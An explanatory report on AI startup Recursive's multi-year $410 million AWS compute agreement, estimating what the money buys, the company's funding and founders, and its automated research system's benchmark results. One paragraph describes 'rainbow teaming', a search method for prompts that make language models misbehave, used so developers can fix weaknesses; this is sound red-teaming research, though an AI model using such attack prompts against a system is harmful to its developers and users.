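# Recursive's $410 million computing deal with Amazon Web Services

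## What did Recursive agree with AWS, and what kind of company is it?

On 28 July 2026 the AI startup Recursive, also called Recursive Superintelligence, announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers in Amazon's data centers. Recursive builds software that does AI research by itself. The software proposes a change to an AI system, tests it in an experiment, checks the result and picks the next experiment. Under the agreement, it will do this on AWS's computers. At the time of the announcement, Recursive was less than a year old, employed about 25 people and had no product on the market.

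The announcement on Amazon's press site (Amazon, 2026) gives few terms beyond the amount, the description "multi-year" and AWS's role as Recursive's cloud provider. Recursive plans to do more than rent machines, as the two companies intend to develop infrastructure together for large-scale automated AI research. Neither has explained what the infrastructure will consist of or who will own it.

Most of the rest is advocacy. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive and co-founder, said the company's system had already outdone years of human optimization work, and that this advantage "will compound" as the system runs on its own. He was referring to its first benchmark results. Jason Bennett, who heads AWS's business with startups and venture capital firms, said that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", because every round of research generates the next experiment.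 Bennett's claim about computing use is different from Socher's claim about results, since a research program can need more and more computing without its results speeding up.

AWS takes no equity in Recursive, according to The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill*, and Forkast also describes a deal for infrastructure only. Chip makers and cloud companies have often invested in the AI firms that buy from them, so some of their money comes back as sales. Recursive, by comparison, is an ordinary customer paying the full cost itself.

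### What the money buys

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power. AI companies need it to train a model (adjust its billions of internal numbers until it does its task well), test it and run it. Most of this work happens on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. A convenient unit of compute is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours.

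In a cloud rental, AWS owns and maintains the machines, and the customer uses them over the internet. A company that buys its own chips also has to find a building, arrange power and cooling, and hire people to keep everything running. Mullick (2026), in *Recursive Superintelligence signs $410 million AWS compute deal*, points out that the agreement lets Recursive expand its research without building and operating all of its own infrastructure, which would be a lot of work for a staff of 25.

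Renting also offers Recursive what Bennett called "elasticity". Suppose Recursive's system has 200 ideas to test, and each trial takes eight chips for eight hours. Running the trials one after another on eight chips would take 67 days, while running them all at once on 1,600 chips would take eight hours. Both use 12,800 GPU-hours, so they cost the same at the same hourly price per chip, and a cloud company with enough spare machines can offer the faster version. Bennett's promise to turn "months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery" depends on running trials at the same time, which works only if they don't depend on one another. A system that uses the outcome of one experiment to choose the next still has to wait for each outcome, however many chips Recursive rents.

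Large customers rarely pay the hourly list price. They usually promise to spend a certain amount (the "committed spend") over a fixed period, and in return the cloud company lowers the price, sets scarce chips aside for them, or both. The customer typically pays as it uses the machines or on an agreed schedule, and often owes the difference if it uses less than it promised. Such a contract gives AWS sales it can plan around and gives Recursive a claim on computing capacity, the supply of which, as Mullick notes, is one of the main constraints on AI companies. But Recursive may have to pay even if its research goes badly. How closely its contract follows this pattern is not public, so $410 million could be a minimum, a fixed price or an estimate.

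### What the machines are for

Recursive takes its name from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) notes that the idea goes back at least to the 1960s. The process is recursive only if the improved AI is also better at improving AI, which is the harder condition to meet. An AI system that finds a way to train models 10% faster has improved AI, but it has not necessarily become any better at finding the next 10%.

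Socher argues in the announcement that this should be possible because "AI is code, and AI can code." On this view, a program that writes good software can rewrite the software it consists of. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm and one of Recursive's two lead investors, writes in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the system is meant to learn to identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code to become more capable.

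The system may change more than the AI model itself. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) lists the model's code, the "harness" (auxiliary programs that developers put around a model to improve its output) and the infrastructure for training and running models. Some of these are much easier to improve than others, because a gain in a program's speed is easier to measure than a gain in a model's reasoning.

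Recursive also describes its approach as "open-ended". In its launch statement, quoted in Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), the company says the fastest path to superintelligence relies on "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". An open-ended algorithm searches without a fixed endpoint. It keeps a varied stock of partial solutions, including some that don't currently look the best, and builds on those that prove useful. Evolution works in roughly this way, a comparison GV also makes. Co-founder Tim Rocktäschel gave another reason for the project, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. He borrowed the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it or use it. Recursive wants to get through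 that barrier.

Recursive plans to work on AI research first and other sciences later. GV describes the first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", working on the science of AI. The founders would then apply their "Eureka machine" to problems such as new drugs, battery chemistry and fusion. In a post that SiliconANGLE quoted, Socher listed the later fields as physics, chemistry and especially pre-clinical biology. Recursive now uses the name Eureka Machine slightly differently, for its automated research system, which will run on AWS.

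In May, The Next Web distinguished Recursive from the large labs by what each sells. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use their models to speed up their own research, but they earn their money from the models. Recursive was betting that the self-improvement loop itself was the product. That is still the best short description of the company, although it has since released a model too.

### Founders, staff and money

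Socher is a German-born computer scientist who earned a doctorate at Stanford and was later chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. He then founded You.com, which sells tools that AI models use to do research online. SiliconANGLE reports that You.com was valued at $1.5 billion in 2025.

GV names seven co-founders besides Socher. Rocktäschel is a professor of AI at University College London and a former principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Alexey Dosovitskiy co-invented the Vision Transformer, a 2020 design that changed how computers process images. Yuandong Tian spent more than a decade at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, where he led work on DarkForest, a program for the board game Go built before DeepMind's AlphaGo became famous. Josh Tobin, Jeff Clune and Tim Shi all worked at OpenAI, according to Pratty (2026), in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises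 $500m*. The seventh is Caiming Xiong. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, advises the company.

Of this earlier work, the Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest to what Recursive now does. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the edited versions and keeps an archive of them to build on. Clune co-wrote the paper about it, and GV says four Recursive employees were also co-authors. So several of the company's people had already built a small self-modifying system before they received hundreds of millions of dollars to try a larger one.

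Recursive probably had eight founders, though sources disagree. SiliconANGLE, citing the New York Times, reports an initial team of seven, made up of Socher and six others. GV's list of names comes to eight, and Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a survey of the field in the Chinese business press, also counts eight. GV's list is better evidence than SiliconANGLE's second-hand count because it gives names and comes from a lead investor.

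Recursive was probably incorporated in December 2025, though reports of its founding date differ by a few weeks. Pratty wrote on 20 April 2026 that it had incorporated four months before. In May, SiliconANGLE wrote that Socher had founded it "earlier this year", and The Next Web described it as four months old, which would mean January. Most likely, the founders registered the company at the very end of 2025 and reporters counted from when work began.

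Sources also differ on whether Recursive is based in London or San Francisco, and there is a reasonable case for either. Tech.eu reports that the company incorporated in London and has offices in both cities, and the British and European technology press tends to treat it as a London firm. The AWS announcement carries a San Francisco dateline, and the World Economic Forum's company profile, *Recursive Superintelligence*, lists it under San Francisco.

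Recursive has a tiny staff for its valuation. Pratty counted about 20 people in April. In May SiliconANGLE reported more than 25 and Tech.eu fewer than 30, and around the time of the AWS deal The Next Web reported about 25, so the company had barely grown in the months after it raised its money. When Recursive announced its funding, BusinessCloud noticed that nobody on LinkedIn listed it as an employer. Recursive has not published a head count since. Its October post about its first model, *Introducing Flint*, refers only to a "small team of people and agents".

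In April the Financial Times reported, according to Pratty, that Recursive had raised $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. By 13 May, when the company came out of "stealth", the period in which a startup works without publicity, it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV and the American venture capital firm Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part, AMD through its venture arm. The Next Web described the round as heavily oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than Recursive accepted. If the $4.65 billion includes the new money, the investors bought about 14% of the company.

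Several of these investors sell computing or belong to groups that do. Nvidia and AMD make the chips, and Alphabet, which owns GV, also owns Google Cloud, one of AWS's main competitors. Recursive signed with Amazon after taking Alphabet's money, so GV's terms evidently did not require it to rent computing only from Google. The Next Web wrote in May that some of the funding would go towards large-scale computing infrastructure for experiments.

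### "Agent count"

Socher explained the imbalance between staff and computing to TechCrunch, the technology news site that first reported the deal. "For us, it's less about headcount and more about agent count," he said. An agent is an AI program that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step.

In an ordinary lab, a researcher has an idea, spends days coding it, starts a training run, and reads the results. Salaries pay for most of this work, and the lab can pursue only as many ideas as its researchers have time for. Recursive wants agents to do the same work. An extra agent is another copy of a program, so it costs nothing to recruit, but it needs chips both to run the model that reads results and writes code and to run the experiments it proposes. The cloud contract would therefore pay for much of the work that salaries cover at other labs. The $410 million deal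 comes to $16.4 million for each of Recursive's 25 employees.

People at Recursive still decide what the system should work on. In its account of its first model, the company says the Eureka Machine "helped develop" nearly every part, which implies that humans did some of the work. Socher's remark describes where he wants spending to go. The $410 million is meant to test whether agents can replace researchers at that rate, and Socher can hardly be neutral on the question, since he is the chief executive and has just signed the contract.

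### Two paraphrases that go too far

Socher also told TechCrunch that the agreement was "likely going to be one of the smallest compute deals" Recursive would sign in the next few years. The Next Web quoted him correctly in the body of its article, but wrote at the top that Recursive had called this the smallest such deal it would ever sign. Socher said only that it was "likely" to be "one of the smallest" over the next few years, which leaves room for smaller deals.

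Even a second deal of the same size would bring the total to $820 million, more than Recursive had raised from investors by July. Socher's forecast therefore implied that the company would find much more money, from investors or customers.

Recursive has committed $410 million to AWS over several years, equal to 63% of the $650 million it raised in May. This is often described as spending two-thirds of its funding, but Recursive may have paid very little of the money by the day of the announcement. No one has published a statement that the whole sum must come out of the May round. Later investment could cover part of it, and so could revenue, if Recursive has any by then. The comparison with the May round is still a useful measure of how large the commitment is for a company of this size.

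### The terms that nobody has published

Neither company has released the contract, and the press reports do not give the following details, each of which would change what the deal means for Recursive.

- How long it runs. "Multi-year" could be two years or five. The average yearly bill would be $205 million in the first case and $82 million in the second.
- Which chips Recursive gets. AWS rents out Nvidia's GPUs and also chips of Amazon's own design, which it calls Trainium. Bennett mentioned "purpose-built compute", and that would suit Amazon's chips, but it is too vague to settle anything. Software that engineers (or agents) have tuned closely for one kind of chip usually needs rewriting for another.
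- When Recursive pays. A large payment at the start would weigh on a young company far more than a bill that begins small and grows with use.
- Whether the deal is exclusive. The announcement calls AWS Recursive's cloud provider, without "exclusive" or "preferred" in front. Socher's talk of further compute deals suggests that he feels free to sign them, though they could of course be with AWS again.
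- How Recursive could get out. It may or may not owe the full amount if it stops early, if another company buys it or if it runs short of money, and it may or may not be able to resell machines it does not need.

A research company's computing needs are hard to predict three years ahead. Recursive also has an unusual reason to want some flexibility in the deal, because its system might find ways to do the same work with less computing.

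### Since July

Socher said products would take "months, not quarters", with the first usable ones due around October. Recursive more or less kept to that timetable, releasing Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop, on 21 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that the model is free and that its license lets anyone use and change it. Flint therefore doesn't, by itself, bring in income to help pay the AWS bill.

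It is not clear whether Recursive has signed another compute deal since July. In mid-October Huxiu still gave the company's valuation as nearly $4.7 billion, the same as in May, so there was no sign by then of a new round at a higher price. Other startups with the same aim had been raising money quickly. By Huxiu's admittedly incomplete count, investors had put more than $3 billion into self-improving AI in six months, including $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, led by former DeepMind researcher David Silver, and $1 billion for Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly of Google, helped to found. A third startup, Mirendil, went within one quarter from a valuation of $1 billion to talks at $5 billion, slightly above Recursive's May valuation.

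## How much computing does $410 million buy, and can Recursive afford it?

Recursive's price is not public, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, $410 million buys about 137 million GPU-hours, enough to run roughly 5,200 chips nonstop for three years. The total could be as low as 29 million hours if Recursive pays full price for the most expensive Nvidia chip on AWS's July price list, or above 200 million if it gets older chips cheaply. Recursive can pay for the deal with the money it raised in May as long as its other costs stay moderate, but it would need new money for a second contract of the same size.

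### How large cloud commitments work

The best guide to the unpublished terms of Recursive's contract is how cloud companies usually deal with large customers, but it isn't known whether the contract follows any of these practices.

AWS sells time on its chips in several standard ways. A customer who pays "on demand" makes no commitment and takes whatever machines are free. Under a Savings Plan, the customer gets a lower price by committing to spend a certain amount per hour for one or three years. These plans have covered Nvidia's B200 chips since June 2025, according to AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025), but they don't reserve any machines. To reserve chips for particular dates, a customer can buy a Capacity Block. Blocks can be booked up to eight weeks ahead, for up to six months, according to AWS (2026). A block contains at most 64 machines, and most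 of AWS's large Nvidia machines hold eight chips, so the biggest block comes to 512 chips. Anyone who wants thousands of guaranteed chips for several years has to negotiate a private contract.

Customers usually get a bigger discount in such a contract if they commit to spending more. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Aran Khanna, whose company Archera insures these commitments, describing them as fixed dollar amounts that customers pay for up to three years. Archera's clients commit to more than they otherwise would, give Archera part of the extra discount, and get money back for any of the commitment they don't use. Khanna profits when customers worry about overcommitting, but the existence of the insurance suggests that many end up with computing they can't use.

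If Recursive promised to spend $410 million over three years but used only $350 million of computing, it would still owe the remaining $60 million under the usual terms. It would then have paid about $1.17 for each dollar of computing it used.

Contracts also differ in how freely the customer can use the money. With a flexible commitment, the customer promises to spend a set amount but can choose among different chips and vary its spending from month to month. A fixed reservation requires the customer to pay for particular chips even when they are idle. If Recursive reserved 5,200 chips at $3 an hour each and kept them busy 70% of the time, each hour of use would cost $4.29 per chip.

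Flexibility matters more over several years because chips improve quickly. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, became generally available on AWS on 1 December 2026 (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). That was only four months after Recursive signed. A customer with a dollar commitment could move to the new chips, while one that had reserved older chips until 2029 would be stuck with them.

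There is weak evidence that Recursive's deal is the flexible kind. Amazon promised "elasticity" in its announcement, and CFi.CN's *自我改进AI公司签亚马逊4.1亿算力协议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes the agreement as flexible support for Recursive's growth. But cloud companies describe most of what they sell as flexible.

If Recursive's commitment is flexible, with a discount but no reservation, it could have to spend money on machines that AWS doesn't have free. A reservation may therefore be worth more to it than a lower price. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS had sold out its large blocks of capacity for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). He added that 2027 was "largely sold out" and that "a good chunk" of 2028 had gone too. AWS keeps some machines back for on-demand customers, but engineers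 discussing Jassy's remarks complained of trouble getting ordinary machines on demand, as InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports.

Sellers of scarce chips can also ask for money early. Khanna said that to get Nvidia's B300 chips, a customer must sign a two-year contract, pay a minimum and put 25 to 30% down. He was discussing smaller cloud companies that specialize in GPUs, so AWS may be more lenient. On a $410 million contract, those terms would require $103 million to $123 million up front.

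### From dollars to chips

At $3 per GPU-hour, $410 million buys 136.7 million GPU-hours. Running one chip nonstop for a year takes 8,760 GPU-hours, so the money would pay for about 5,200 chips running nonstop for three years, or 7,800 for two. This assumes that Recursive spends everything on chips, although storage and other services will take a share.

How much computing $410 million buys depends heavily on the price per hour. The table below gives the result at $2, $3 and $5, and at the list prices in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which are for short reservations in the United States. Those list prices took effect in July 2026, the month Recursive signed, and AWS planned to revise them in October.

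| Price per chip-hour | What the price represents | Chip-hours for $410 million | Chips running for three years | Chips running for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Low assumption | 205 million | 7,800 | 11,700 |
| $2.24 | Amazon Trainium2, list price | 183 million | 7,000 | 10,500 |
| $3.00 | Middle assumption | 137 million | 5,200 | 7,800 |
| $5.00 | High assumption | 82 million | 3,100 | 4,700 |
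| $5.19 | Nvidia H100, list price | 79 million | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| $5.97 | Nvidia H200, lowest list price | 69 million | 2,600 | 3,900 |
| $12.36 | Nvidia B200, list price | 33 million | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| $14.04 | Nvidia B300, list price | 29 million | 1,100 | 1,700 |

The low assumption comes from the research group Epoch AI, which used $2 per H100-hour as the general industry rate, with a range of $1.50 to $3, when it estimated OpenAI's spending on computing. But that rate now looks out of date for AWS. A price of $3 would be 42% below AWS's July price, and $2 would be 61% below it. Long contracts normally cost less per hour than short reservations, but AWS has little reason to discount heavily when it has nearly run out of capacity. For H100s, a price between $3 and $5 seems most likely, which would give Recursive between 82 million and 137 million GPU-hours in total.

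Newer chips cost more per hour because they do more work in that time. At AWS's list prices, a B200 costs 2.4 times as much as an H100, so it is the better buy only for work it finishes more than 2.4 times as fast. Recursive may therefore get at least as much computing done by renting 1,300 B200s as by renting 3,000 H100s.

AWS's list prices for the newest chips also look high beside what others pay. The main training run for CloverLM, a language model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), took about 1,600 B300-hours. *Speedrunning GPT3*, a paper by the model's developers, puts the cost at between $5,600 on spare machines and $10,000 on demand, or $3.50 to $6.25 per hour. The same run would cost about $22,500 at AWS's July price. Recursive would have had a good argument for a lower price if it asked for B300s.

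Amazon's own Trainium chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. At list price, $410 million buys more than twice as many hours on a Trainium2 as on an Nvidia H100, but the two chips don't do the same amount of work in an hour. According to Tom's Hardware, AWS claims that customers save 30 to 40% by using Trainium instead of comparable Nvidia machines. If that held for Recursive's work, $410 million spent on Trainium would buy as much computing as $586 million to $683 million spent on Nvidia chips. AWS's figure leaves out the work of adapting software to Trainium, though Recursive might find this easier than most customers because its agents write and tune software.

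Prices can also change during the contract. AWS cut its on-demand price for H100 machines by up to 45% in June 2025, but the price of reserving chips has risen since. The hourly price of a reserved machine with eight H200s rose from $34.61 to $39.80 in January 2026, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. In July it rose to $47.76, 38% more than at the start of the year. The July increase did not apply to Trainium, according to Newsquawk's *AWS (AMZN) is raising the price for its AI workload rental service*.

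If Recursive negotiated a fixed price per hour, later increases won't affect it, but it won't benefit if prices fall again. If it negotiated a percentage off AWS's list price, what it pays will rise and fall with that price. A further 20% rise would then cut the computing it can still buy by a sixth.

### What an experiment costs

These quantities are easier to judge when compared with the experiments Recursive runs. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* points out that an automated research system is limited by how much compute it has and how efficiently it uses that compute.

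Some of Recursive's experiments use very little computing. Its June article *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes one test in which the system has to train a small language model as well as it can in five minutes on a single GPU. At $3 an hour, one attempt costs 25 cents. With 5,200 chips, Recursive could make about 1.5 million such attempts a day, which is more than it could easily find worthwhile ideas for.

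Larger experiments cost far more. OpenRSI Foundation's *OpenRSI Index*, a benchmark still in preview, tests AI agents on the kind of work that goes into developing real models. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and a research lab at Amazon jointly lead it. One task concerns pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The agent has to design a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters as it learns, with a budget of 18,432 H100 GPU-hours. That is equivalent to running 128 chips for six days and costs about $55,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

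The task uses six models of increasing size because an optimizer that helps a small model may not help a larger one. Training the smallest, with 550 million parameters, takes 17.6 GPU-hours and costs about $53. Training the largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, takes 2,932 GPU-hours and costs nearly $8,800. Training all six once costs about $10,800, four-fifths of which goes to the largest model, so the budget would cover training the full set five times.

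The foundation's other two sample tasks are similar in scale. Training a 122-billion-parameter model by trial and error after its pretraining takes 20,864 GPU-hours, or about $63,000. The image-generation task takes 5,815 GPU-hours, or about $17,000.

Testing ideas on small models is therefore very cheap compared with confirming that they work on large ones. Ten thousand of the five-minute tests would cost $2,500, less than a third of the cost of training the largest model in the pretraining task once. If Recursive's system tests ideas on small models first and tries only the best on large ones, the number of ideas Recursive can afford to confirm will limit its progress long before the number it can afford to test does. At $3 an hour, $410 million would pay for about 7,400 runs of the pretraining task, or nearly seven a day for three years. At $5 an hour, it would pay for about 4,400.

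These prices leave out the chips that the agents run on. If the agents used half of Recursive's computing, Recursive could run only half as many experiments. It hasn't published how it divides its computing between agents and experiments.

### What a whole model costs

Complete models give a better sense of what the contract could produce. Poolside, a startup that builds coding models, began training Laguna S 2.1 on 22 May 2026 on 4,096 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It released the model 60 days later, according to *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1* in Air Street Press, an investment firm's newsletter. The Decoder reports the same number of chips and, citing Poolside, a total time of less than nine weeks. Laguna has 118 billion parameters and uses about 8 billion of them at a time, according to Poolside's website.

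If all 4,096 chips ran for the full 60 days, Poolside used 5.9 million GPU-hours. That would cost $17.7 million at $3 an hour, or about $35 million at AWS's lowest July price for an H200. The estimate assumes that every chip stayed busy during the later stages of training, which may not be true. It also leaves out salaries, data and the earlier experiments Poolside ran to learn how to train the model.

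On the same $3 assumption, Recursive's contract would pay for about 23 projects of this size. Its 5,200 chips would make a cluster only slightly larger than the one Poolside used to train a single mid-sized model. Recursive could therefore train models like Laguna regularly, but each training run would occupy most of its chips for weeks and leave few for other experiments.

$410 million would pay for at most one training run on the scale of the largest models, and perhaps not even that. Epoch AI estimated that one big OpenAI run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges multiply to 86 million GPU-hours, or 63% of what Recursive would get at $3 an hour, and the high ends to nearly 400 million. $410 million is still a lot for a company of 25 people to spend on experiments, but if Recursive wants to compete with the largest labs' models, its system will have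 to find much cheaper ways to train its own.

### How long Recursive's money lasts

The contract leaves $240 million of the $650 million that Recursive raised in May. Unless more money comes in, that has to cover all other expenses for as long as the contract runs. Recursive could spend up to $120 million a year on them if the contract lasts two years, $80 million if it lasts three, and $48 million if it lasts five. Even $48 million a year is $1.9 million for each of its 25 employees. Good AI researchers are expensive, but a company this small should be able to stay under that limit.

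Two sets of assumptions give estimates of how long the full $650 million might last. In both, Recursive had all the money when it signed the contract, pays AWS the same amount each year, earns nothing, and keeps renting computing at the same rate after the contract ends.

- In the cautious case, assume a three-year contract and other costs of $40 million a year. The AWS bill is $137 million a year and total spending is $177 million. The money lasts about three years and eight months, until spring 2030.
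- In the faster case, assume a two-year contract and other costs of $100 million a year, because Recursive hires more people or pays for other companies' models. The AWS bill is $205 million a year and total spending is $305 million. The money lasts just over two years, until about September 2028.

Recursive had already spent some of the money by July, so the real dates would be slightly earlier. A large upfront payment would leave Recursive with less cash early on, when it has the least to show new investors, but it would not change the total.

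Recursive can afford the contract in both cases, but not the further deals that Socher expects. A second contract of the same size would cost $170 million more than Recursive would have left after paying for the first, even before salaries. If, in the cautious case, it signed another three-year, $410 million contract a year after the first, its spending would rise to $313 million a year. Its money would run out two and a half years after the first contract began, with much of the second still unpaid.

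Investors are the most likely source of more money. If they still valued Recursive at $4.65 billion before their investment, it could raise another $410 million by selling about 8% of the company. Borrowing would be harder because lenders usually want steady income or property as security, and Recursive can't pledge chips it rents. A second three-year contract of the same size would cost about $137 million a year, but Recursive has almost no revenue, and its first model, Flint, is free to download.

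Recursive could also get more out of the money it has already promised. The Next Web points out that much of what Recursive's system has produced so far makes computing cheaper. Part of the AWS bill therefore pays for work that lowers the cost of later experiments. If Recursive could do the same work with 10% less computing, its $410 million would go as far as $456 million did before. But if it has promised AWS a minimum amount, the savings would let it run more experiments but wouldn't reduce its bill.

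## What does Recursive's research system do with the computing, and what has it achieved?

Recursive's research system, the Eureka Machine, uses computing to run many experiments on AI models, and to run the agents that design those experiments and read the results. In June 2026 it beat the best earlier results on three small engineering problems, two of them by about 3%. It also helped build Flint, Recursive's coding model for laptops, which is unusually fast for how well it codes. All of this work improved other models and programs, not the system itself.

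### How the system runs an experiment

People give the system a target. In NanoChat, the five-minute training test and one of the three June problems, the target was the best possible small language model. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, its report on the tests, Recursive describes a loop of five steps:

1. The system proposes a change, such as making the model wider.
2. It writes the change into the training program.
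3. It runs the program and measures how good the resulting model is.
4. If the score has improved, it checks whether the improvement is real.
5. It uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment.

Training a model involves random choices, so the same program gets a slightly different score each time. Anyone who tries 500 changes and keeps the one with the best score is therefore partly selecting for luck. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the experiment with different "seeds", the numbers that determine the random choices. Recursive used ten seeds for its final NanoChat result. Averaging ten runs leaves only about a third of the random error of a single run, but it takes ten times as much computing, so it is worth doing only for changes that already look promising.

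The system runs many lines of research at once and combines the good ones. For example, if one line shows that a wider model helps and another produces a better way to adjust the model during training, the system can put both changes into one program. It still has to test the combination, because two changes that each save five seconds may save only six together if they speed up the same part of the work.

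AI research suits this kind of automation because every experiment is a program. Running one needs only chips, so nearly all of the cost is computing. Socher said in Amazon's announcement that closing the loop properly would automate "the scientific method itself", but in many other sciences someone has to mix chemicals or grow cells to get a result.

### The ideas from evolution

Socher explained the thinking behind the system in a 1 July talk that shared its title with the June report, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. He pointed to evolution, which produced animals from bacteria without a plan, by varying what already existed and keeping what survived. He also cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who saw science as a similar process in which theories compete and tests eliminate the weaker ones. The Eureka Machine likewise proposes changes and uses experiments to eliminate the weaker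 ones.

The simplest search of this kind keeps only the best solution found so far and tries to improve it, so it can get stuck. For example, a larger model might score worse on NanoChat because it learns too slowly to get far in five minutes. If another change later speeds up training, the larger model could become the best option, but a search that had discarded it would have to find it again. Open-ended algorithms therefore keep solutions that currently score worse.

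One example of the approach is "rainbow teaming", which GV credits Recursive's founders with pioneering. It searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. The search sorts prompts into a grid by kind of harm and style of attack. Each new prompt is compared only with the one already in its square, and replaces it if it works better. This gives developers a variety of successful prompts rather than many versions of the same one.

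Recursive says only that the Eureka Machine uses "principles of open-ended algorithms", so it isn't clear how closely the system follows this pattern. For each of the June problems, people had already set the goal as a single fixed score, and the system was free to choose how to pursue it.

Pursuing several lines of research takes more computing than pursuing only the best one, and most of the extra lines produce nothing useful. But the lines don't depend on each other's results, so they can run at the same time and make full use of a large cluster.

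Socher bases his argument that automated research will beat human research mostly on the history of language software. Linguists once worked out by hand which features of a sentence a program should use, and results improved when neural networks learned those features from data. Researchers still make many decisions by hand when they build a model, and Socher expects a similar gain from automating them. The comparison seems fair for problems with a quick, clear score. It is less convincing for deciding which problems to work on, because no five-minute test can show whether a system chose the right one.

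### The three results of June 2026

Recursive published its first results on 11 June. It had picked problems with clear scores, quick experiments and little random variation. These conditions suit an automated system, but much of AI research is harder to measure.

| Benchmark | Task | Hardware | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes | One Nvidia B200 | 0.9372 bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9109 bits per byte |
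| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible | Eight Nvidia H100s | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Write fast versions of 235 small programs for an AI chip | Nvidia B200 | 0.699 (highest possible about 1.0) | 0.754 |

#### NanoChat

The NanoChat problem comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who published a simple program that lets an AI agent work on it overnight. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents then worked on it through a community project, autoresearch@home. Recursive compared its system with the community's best solution, which is a higher standard than the result of Karpathy's single night of work.

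The score, in bits per byte, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Better predictions make it possible to record the text in fewer bits, so a lower score is better. Recursive's system started from the same program as the others. It searched on H100 chips, and Recursive then ran the solution on a B200 to compare it with the public results. The score fell from 0.9372 to 0.9109, a reduction of 2.8%.

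That percentage is hard to interpret because language models improve by small amounts on this measure. Training time is a clearer guide to the gain. Recursive's program reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as the community's best program. The search took a day or two, according to Socher.

The improvement in the best solutions came from combining changes to the model's architecture, its training procedure and the settings that control how the program is turned into instructions for the chip. One of the largest gains came when the system added tables with entries for pairs and triples of neighboring tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models process. The model could then look up useful information about a common pair such as "New York" instead of working it out each time.

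There are far too many possible pairs to give each its own entry, so the program uses a formula, called a hash, to assign them to a limited number of slots. A simplified version published with Socher's talk multiplies the first token's number by 31, adds the second token's number, divides by 4,096 and uses the remainder as the slot number. If token 72 follows token 500, the pair goes to slot 3,284. Some unrelated pairs share a slot, so the model also learns how much weight to give the information stored there. A lookup takes very little time, which matters when the whole training run lasts five minutes.

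Researchers had used related techniques before. The system's contribution was to find a version that worked in this setting and combine it with the other changes. Much of the AI research done by people is also this kind of work.

Recursive also tried a much worse starting point, a basic language model with a standard training method. The system cut the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. This gain was almost five times as large as the one in the main test, but the system may have reproduced some known improvements instead of discovering them. Recursive points out that the language models inside its system may have learned many public techniques in training, including the community's own. The company concludes only that its search can put together a competitive program from a weak start, which the evidence supports. The finished program also differed in several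 ways from the public one, so the system did not simply copy it.

#### NanoGPT

The aim of the NanoGPT Speedrun is to train a model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. People, often with help from AI, had already set 83 records over more than a year, so most of the easy improvements were gone. Recursive's system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a 2.8% reduction that Socher's slides describe as similar to, or larger than, recent human improvements.

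Recursive has given different times for this run. It reported 77.5 seconds in the June report, the files it released include 77.3 seconds on another set of eight H100s, and Socher said roughly 70 seconds in the talk, probably rounding loosely. The 77.5-second figure is the best one to use because Recursive gave it alongside the 79.7-second time it was trying to beat. The speedrun's organizers had not yet officially timed the program when the conference published its write-up of the talk.

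It is also uncertain how much the record matters outside the competition. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a Prime Intellect study of 18 AI models on a related speedrun, expresses no strong belief that methods from such contests would be used in real model training.

#### SOL-ExecBench

SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from Nvidia, scores the speed of kernels, the small programs that perform single operations on an AI chip, such as multiplying tables of numbers. A kernel scores 0.5 if it is as fast as a well-optimized version in PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use, and 1.0 if it reaches the estimated maximum speed the chip allows.

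Recursive's system raised the best average score over 235 kernels from 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the gap between the earlier best and 1.0. The score is not a direct measure of speed, so this doesn't mean the kernels ran 18% faster.

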